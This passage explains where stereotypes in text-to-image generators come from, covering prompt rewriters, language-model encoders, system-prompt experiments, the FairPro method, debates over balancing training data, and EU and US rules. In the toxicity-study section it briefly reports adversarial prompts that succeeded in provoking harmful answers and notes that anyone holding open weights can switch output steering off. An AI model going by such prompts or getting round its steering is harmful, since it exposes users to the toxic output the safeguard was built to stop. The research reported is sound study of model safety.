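Flattening in the pictures rose most for the United Kingdom, by 52% on FLUX.2 and 34% on SDXL Lightning. Some of the scores behind these percentages are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares. Perhaps the team added the shares instead of averaging them, which would not change the percentages.

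A generator will predictably draw a koala when the prompt mentions one, but the generators drew far fewer of these emblems from the original prompts. FLUX.2's pictures of Australia led to the word "desert" only when the prompts had been rewritten. Since the same generator drew both sets of pictures, its own training data can't account for the difference.

India was a partial exception, because both generators drew clichés of it even without rewriting. FLUX.2's pictures from the original prompts already featured bindis, dhotis and curry, and rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. On SDXL Lightning, rewriting didn't significantly raise India's markedness. So for some countries, the image data contribute a good deal to the stereotypes.

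The experiment also can't show how much of the stereotyping in the commercial products came from rewriting, because it used different image generators. Imagen 4 would have allowed a more direct test, since developers could switch its rewriter on and off. The audit gives a rough indication for the three commercial systems. On average, 33–46% of the 20 most distinctive words in the descriptions of their pictures were also among the 20 most distinctive words in the rewritten prompts. The rest may have come from the image generators or from less distinctive words in the rewritten prompts.

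In a smaller follow-up on Switzerland, the team compared translated prompts, English prompts and rewritten English prompts. As before, rewriting added clichés, including lederhosen and fondue, on top of the effect of language. This extends the result to only one country beyond the four English-speaking settings.

### Generators that read the prompt with a language model

A language model can affect the picture even if it never writes a new prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, but some newer systems use a full language model instead and pass its internal vectors straight to the image generator. FLUX.2, for example, uses Mistral Small. An audit of rewritten prompts would miss any stereotypes that enter this way.

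In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four generators of this type with four older designs that use simpler text encoders. They made four versions of a prompt for each of 256 occupations: the job alone ("a botanist"), the job with one attribute ("an Asian botanist"), the job with an attribute and an activity, and a long description written by a language model. Each generator drew ten pictures for each of the 1,024 prompts.

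Another model then judged the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people in the pictures. The bias score for each attribute runs from 0, when all categories are equally common, to 1, when every picture falls into the same one. If the prompt gave an attribute, the researchers left it out of the score. The scores are high partly because of how they are calculated. There were three gender categories, so even an equal split between men and women would score above 0, and ten pictures can't spread evenly over seven ethnic groups.

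The generators with language models were more skewed on average, at every level of detail. With a second judge, the older designs scored between 0.806 and 0.842, while SANA 1.5 scored 0.862 and Qwen-Image 0.867. These gaps are small and depend somewhat on the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, FLUX.1 Kontext, an older design, scored 0.886, higher than SANA's 0.859. When the researchers regrouped people's ages, SANA's score was in the middle of the older designs' scores. The eight generators also differ in training pictures and size, so the comparison can't show that the language model causes the extra skew.

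### Changing the standing instructions

Park and colleagues found a possible cause by changing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer gives the language model along with every request. Qwen-Image's instructions are to describe colours, shapes, sizes and the like, and don't mention people. Yet when they removed the system prompts, the language models' vectors for occupations became less strongly associated with one gender. They also had the language models turn their internal vectors back into words, and found fewer gendered words without the system prompt.

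With the system prompt in place, those words matched the people in the pictures 64% of the time. This fits the idea that the language model's assumptions reach the picture, but some matches would occur by chance, especially for jobs where the words and the pictures both nearly always depict men.

The effect on the finished pictures was small, as the table shows for prompts that gave only an occupation.

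| Instructions | Bias, Qwen-Image | Bias, SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| The same fairness instruction every time | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Default system prompt, but a fairer rewrite of the user's words | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

Most of the skew remained without any system prompt, so it must come mainly from the weights of the language model or the image generator. A general instruction to be fair made both systems slightly worse.

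The researchers' own remedy, FairPro, has the generator's language model write a new system prompt for each request. The model first lists stereotypes the request might trigger, then writes instructions that avoid them without changing anything the user specified. For "a female data engineer", the person should stay female while age and ethnicity vary. This output-level correction made generation 5% slower on Qwen-Image and 23% slower on SANA.

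Across all four kinds of prompt, FairPro lowered the average score from 0.902 to 0.844 on Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.790 on SANA, but the pictures were still heavily skewed. Most of the improvement was in gender and ethnicity, and age hardly changed. Both generators did almost as well as before on a general test of following prompts, although SANA's pictures of occupations matched their prompts a little less closely. The prompts were all about occupations, so we don't know whether FairPro would repeat Gemini's mistakes with historical groups.

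### What balanced pictures can't change

A prompt rewriter can specify a person's gender before the image generator starts. To make their long prompts, Park and colleagues had the language model Qwen2.5-7B expand the occupations into descriptions. "A home health aide" became "a professional woman in her late 40s", and the cab driver became a man with a weathered face.

Suppose a rewriter names a gender in a share r of the prompts for some job and chooses a woman in a share f of those. If the generator always draws the gender it is given, then

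share of women = r · f + (1 − r) · g,

where g is the share of women it draws when the prompt leaves gender open. Balancing the training pictures changes only g. With invented figures of r = 0.6 and f = 0.9, a generator that is perfectly balanced on its own (g = 0.5) would still draw women 74% of the time. The assumption is close to the truth for Stable Diffusion, as Seshadri and colleagues found. A generator that follows prompts more faithfully would also follow the rewriter's stereotypes more faithfully.

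A developer who corrects only the training images can't remove the stereotypes that a system's language models learned from text. Balancing LAION wouldn't have corrected Stable Diffusion's text encoder either, but the problem is now larger because the language models in these systems learned from huge collections of text, often at a different company from the one that trained the image generator. To find these stereotypes, the developer has to test the whole system with its rewriter and system prompt, then run the image generator without either for comparison.

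## Arguments for and against correcting bias in training

Prompt rewriters can add stereotypes that don't come from the training pictures, but whether developers should also correct the pictures is a separate question. Supporters of correction in training favour it because it affects everyone who uses the model. Critics object to applying one correction to everyone when people disagree about what it should aim for. They also object that balancing a dataset means sorting millions of strangers by race and gender. An older dispute is about whether the data cause the bias.

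### Is the data to blame?

In June 2020, Twitter users tried PULSE, a program that turns a pixelated face into a sharp one that would look the same if shrunk. It generated a white man's face from a pixelated portrait of Barack Obama. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, commented that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said the network had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then a leader of Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

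The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the exchange. LeCun then said he had meant only this case, and he listed five sources of bias: the data, the features engineers choose, the model's architecture, the training objective and how people deploy the system. But he still thought data were the main source in modern networks, which learn their own features. He thought the most efficient fix was to equalise how often each category appears during training, which is close to what Google later did with CLIP. Another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, objected that equalising the categories is also an algorithmic choice.

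To show that the training objective matters, El Mahdi El Mhamdi wrote that a system trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised squared error, but might make more people look Black if it minimised absolute error. He was right that the objective matters, but the effect can go the other way. Suppose that 80% of the faces that fit a blurred picture have light skin, coded 1, and 20% have dark skin, coded 0, and the program must give a single answer. With the same data, squared error is lowest at 0.8, a compromise between the two, while absolute error is lowest at 1, so everyone comes out light-skinned.

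Gebru's main objection was broader than this. VentureBeat quotes her saying in a tutorial that "Fairness is about society as well". LeCun was explaining one program's mistake, while she was objecting to the idea that a better dataset would end the harm, so both could be right. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophy paper, describes debates about algorithmic bias as often acrimonious, with people talking past one another.

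Hooker (2021) argues in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* that a model's bias doesn't come only from its dataset, because some design choices do more harm than others. Her examples include the length of training and *differential privacy*, a technique that limits how much any one training example can affect the model. This limit may prevent the model from learning most of what it would have learned about a group with twenty examples, while it has little effect on what the model learns about a group with thousands.

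She also thinks that correcting the data requires too much of developers. *Bias in the Machine?* argues that correction works only if developers know in advance which attributes lead to harm and have complete, reliable labels for them. Even then, a model may pick up the same information from other cues. Changing the model's design could be less burdensome.

The evidence on image models supports parts of both views. Counts of men and women in LAION-400M predict most of the variation in CLIP's gender associations, as LeCun would expect. But balancing the data removed only part of the gap in Google's SigLIP, and the guidance scale can change who appears in a picture even when the data stays the same. LeCun would change the data and Hooker would also look at the model's design, but both would act before the model is finished.

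### What a correction in training reaches

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend using balanced data from the start of training. A good reason to do so is that many products contain a model like CLIP. They point out that the model's bias can resurface in captioning and image search, and that fields such as healthcare increasingly use such models. Correcting the bias once, at the source, could in principle benefit all of these uses.

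The case for correcting bias in training is particularly strong for open models. A company that runs its own service can rewrite every prompt to counter the skew, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the rewriter and get the skew back. Removing a correction from the weights takes further training.

Fine-tuning is common, though, and the experiments by Google and by Steed and colleagues suggest that it can undo much of a correction. The argument is therefore stronger for people who use a released model unchanged than for those who fine-tune it.

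*Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests why some corrections may last longer than others. The researchers removed text related to biological threats from a language model's training data, and the model's ignorance of the subject proved hard to reverse. Filtering out toxic text seems to have a less lasting effect. The researchers speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can't easily reconstruct, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require it. A stereotype is more like a tendency, since an image generator needs no rare facts to draw a man for "engineer". If the same distinction applies to image generators, removing stereotyped examples from their training data may give little lasting protection.

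A change to a public dataset can also affect other companies' models. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), which is about language models, warns that people who filter or manipulate public data can influence models without their developers knowing. If LAION had balanced its datasets by gender, Stable Diffusion would have learned from the balanced pictures without its developers having to do anything. That would benefit anyone who agreed with LAION's target, but someone who disagreed with it might not know that LAION had set one.

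### Prompts nobody foresaw

Output rules work only on requests that someone anticipated. Fair Diffusion steers only the subjects in its table, and Google's attempt to make Gemini show a range of people failed on historical groups that the company hadn't allowed for. When the user has already specified race and gender, a rule that adds them to the prompt also does nothing about stereotyped clothes or surroundings. Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), a policy brief by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that DALL·E showed substantial biases despite the guardrails OpenAI said it had added.

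But developers who correct the data also have to anticipate problems. Google's list of proxies, for example, left out colours. A model may still apply what it learns in training to cases that nobody listed, as Shen and colleagues' fine-tuned model did with occupations that weren't in the training prompts. Some newer output methods, such as FairPro, don't need a fixed list either.

Output rules are harder to apply to labelling. When a photo archive uses CLIP to label its pictures, the input is a photograph, so there is no prompt to rewrite. Setting a separate cut-off for each label wouldn't solve the problem, because CLIP accepts any text as a label. Search is easier to correct without retraining, because a search engine can reorder its results, or search for both "engineer" and "woman engineer" and mix the results. Developers would still have to decide which searches to correct.

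### One job, three targets

The main argument against correcting bias in training is that people disagree about what the target should be, and a dataset can be adjusted to match only one target. Friedrich and colleagues argue that committing to a single target defeats the purpose of training one large model for many uses.

The correction needed depends on the target, as the example of pilots shows. With the "face" prompt, 34.7% of the pilots Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated were women. The table shows the changes needed to match the share of women among pilots in Seshadri and colleagues' LAION sample, the share in the US workforce, or an even split. The last column assumes that a developer starts with 1,000 pictures of pilots, 304 of women and 696 of men, and reaches the target by removing pictures.

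| Target | Share of women | Change needed in the model's output | Pictures to drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 30.4% | −4.3 points | None |
| US workforce | 9% | −25.7 points | 235 of women |
| Even split | 50% | +15.3 points | 392 of men |

The share of women in the model's pictures of pilots is close to the share in its training data. It is almost four times the share among working pilots, but still less than half. To match the workforce, the developer would have to remove more than three-quarters of the training pictures of women pilots, and few people would consider that removing a stereotype. LAION's figure may also be misleading, because "pilot" can mean the first episode of a television series, so some of the women may be actors.

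For other jobs, all three targets require a correction in the same direction. The same model drew so few women as chief executives that it would have to draw more to meet any of the targets, so a developer could make a good deal of progress before having to choose one.

Workforce figures also cover only a fraction of what people ask image generators for. Girrbach and colleagues used 3,217 prompts about activities, places, objects and jobs, of which only 365 had a matching figure in the US labour statistics. On average, women appeared in about 3% of the pictures for prompts about mowing and 88% of those for prompts about baby care. The researchers suspect that the generators exaggerate real differences here too, but had no comparable statistics to check this against. A developer who wanted to correct these pictures would have to choose a target without an official figure.

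The right target may also change over time. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a society might want to over-represent a group temporarily, to draw attention to discrimination or to encourage young people to enter a profession. A target is much easier to change when it is a setting than when it is built into a dataset of billions of pictures.

A model has a default mix of people it depicts even if nobody chooses one. If developers leave the data alone, that default comes from whatever websites published, plus any skew the model adds. Letting users choose their own target doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to decide what people get if they never open the settings. Disagreement about the target is therefore a good reason to keep it adjustable, but a weaker one for leaving the web's mix in place.

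### Sorting strangers by race and gender

To balance a dataset, a developer has to know the demographics of the people in it. *Eyes Off My Data*, by the non-profit Partnership on AI, lists risks of collecting this information. A company may put people in the wrong category or use their data in ways they didn't expect, and the harm can be worse for groups that already face discrimination. People in web-scraped pictures have even less control over their data than a company's customers. When researchers labelled the 200 million people in LAION-400M, they couldn't ask for consent, and many of those people probably don't know they are in the dataset.

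The labels can also be wrong, particularly for race, where even human labellers often disagree. Balancing a dataset with such labels therefore relies partly on guesses about the people pictured. If the classifier makes more mistakes with one group than another, the correction will work less well for that group.

A developer can limit the harm of labelling people by using the labels to calculate weights and then deleting them, without ever attaching them to names. Refusing to label anyone also has a drawback, because nobody could have measured how often LAION's captions pair crime words with Middle Eastern and Black people without labelling the pictures by race.

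Correcting a finished model raises fewer of these concerns. During fine-tuning, Shen and colleagues' software labels faces that the model has generated, not those of real people. The classifier it uses did learn from labelled photographs of real people, but that takes far fewer images than LAION contains. The objection about consent therefore applies more to balancing a web scrape than to correcting bias in training generally.

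### What a model loses with the data

Removing pictures can also remove knowledge. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* points out that a language model can't produce information missing from its original training data unless later training or the prompt supplies it. An image model has the same problem when a developer removes pictures to balance a dataset.

Balancing the data doesn't have to make a model worse. It didn't reduce the quality of Google's SigLIP model, and developers can add pictures instead of removing them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding documents about well-behaved AI to a language model's training data improved its behaviour more than only removing documents about badly behaved AI. That study was about text, but it fits the idea that a model learns more when developers add pictures of women engineers than when they remove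 some of the pictures of men.

### Does a model need bad examples?

Another objection is that a model may need to see bad data to avoid imitating it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with toxic text, but did not study images or stereotypes about occupations.

Their reasoning starts from how a network stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the network's internal space, and a network has more concepts than dimensions, so some of the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's *entanglement* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

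Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| for all j ≠ i,

where vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. If toxicity shares a direction with, say, informal speech, then pushing the model away from toxicity also makes it worse at informal speech.

In a toy experiment, researchers trained small networks with four dimensions on 12 artificial sequences. Four dimensions are too few to keep 12 sequences fully separate, so the average entanglement can't fall below √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43. When the researchers added more examples of the four rarest sequences, the entanglement of those sequences fell towards the average for the others. So a network may represent a concept more distinctly when it sees the concept more often.

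The researchers then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small language model, on a fixed amount of text from C4, a cleaned web scrape, and a varying amount from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They varied 4chan's share of the data from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained each version twice.

To steer a model away from toxicity, they first trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of the model's attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another. They then chose 30 heads and shifted their activity away from toxicity while the model wrote. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it is an output-level correction. The table shows how toxic the models' text was on two tests, from 0 to 100. The last column is the error in predicting ordinary web text, which rises as steering damages the model's general ability.

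| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% from 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

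The model trained partly on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model without steering, but less toxic when both were weakly steered. It was also hardly worse at predicting ordinary text. The benefit peaked when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan and shrank at higher percentages.

The advantage is less clear when steering leaves both models with similar prediction error. Medium steering raises the 4chan model's error to 2.85, and strong steering raises the clean model's to 2.88. At these settings, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 compared with 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts.

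A separate test supports the main finding. The researchers fine-tuned the models with DPO, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. The clean model then scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on Real Toxicity Prompts, while the model trained on 10% 4chan data scored 27.5 and 13.0. Fine-tuning on example answers made much less difference. The researchers also used 200 adversarial prompts to try to provoke harmful answers. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time with the clean model and 38.5% with the 4chan model, a difference that could be due to chance.

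This argument applies better to deleting data than to balancing it. C4 text contains very little toxicity, so the clean model had few examples to learn the concept from. But a dataset with equal numbers of men and women engineers still contains many of both, and Google's balanced models could tell men from women as well as before. The finding is more relevant to a developer who wants to remove every hateful caption. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which filtering out toxic text made a language model worse at recognising toxicity, and a CLIP model trained without hateful captions might similarly be worse at detecting hateful pictures.

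The experiment also shows a drawback for open models. The version that is easiest to steer is the most toxic without steering, and anyone who downloads the weights can switch the steering off. If stereotypes worked the same way, keeping more of them in the data could help a company that controls its own service but harm people who use uncorrected copies of its model.

### The cost of changing course

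*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* also notes that only well-resourced developers can change the original training data substantially and retrain from scratch. Each of Google's small CLIP runs took about 2,000 chip-hours, compared with about 384 for Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning, though the comparison is rough because the chips differ. Editing an instruction to a prompt rewriter takes almost no compute by comparison.

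Cost also affects how quickly a developer can fix a mistake. If an instruction has the wrong target, the company can change it the same day for everyone who uses its service. A wrong target in the training data affects the model until the company corrects or replaces it, and remains in copies that people have already downloaded.

Cost is a strong argument against retraining a finished model just to change its gender balance. It is a weaker argument against correcting bias in a new model, because the company will pay for that training run anyway. Labelling and balancing the data add to the cost, but developers already run billions of pictures through several filters before training.

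### European and American rules

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data used to train high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the data to be examined for possible biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination. The data must also be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, according to the extracts in Davenport (2025), *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*.

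The article sets no target for the share of pilots who are women. It ties representativeness to the system's purpose, so developers have little reason to treat the web's mix as the right one, but it doesn't require an even split. It also doesn't apply to an image generator merely because its pictures are stereotyped. If a company builds a hiring tool on CLIP, that company is responsible for complying, even though it can't inspect CLIP's training data.

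Nobody has to comply with Article 10 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). According to the information site *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months, to December 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products.

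The same amendments make it easier to label people to correct bias. EU data protection law gives special protection to data about racial or ethnic origin, but not gender. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use specially protected data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. According to the law firm Steptoe, this exception now also covers other AI systems and models, but only if using the data is strictly necessary to prevent unlawful discrimination or risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. An image generator's developer could therefore have a legal basis for labelling race in its training data, but it would have to show that the labels were strictly necessary, which may be hard for pictures of engineers.

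The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, directs US federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a threat to reliable AI, and counts the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's output as DEI. One of its examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, which matches what Gemini did.

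The order governs only what agencies buy, not what companies may sell to the public. It defines a language model by its ability to answer in natural language, so a chatbot that also generates images fits the definition, but a stand-alone image generator doesn't clearly fit it.

The order doesn't distinguish between corrections in training and at output, but its disclosure rules may favour corrections at output. It permits some ideological judgments if the user asks for them or can readily find out about them, and companies can meet this requirement by disclosing material such as the system prompt. A company can show an agency a written instruction to vary the people in its pictures, but it would be harder to explain how billions of weighted training examples have changed a model. A company could also defend a target based on workforce shares as factual more easily than an even split.

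The two sets of rules don't directly conflict. The American order is also against discrimination by race or sex, and Article 10 doesn't require models to change how they depict the Founding Fathers. But a company that sells the same chatbot to European employers and American agencies may have to explain the same correction to the Europeans as a remedy for bias in its data and to the Americans as something other than an ideological judgment.
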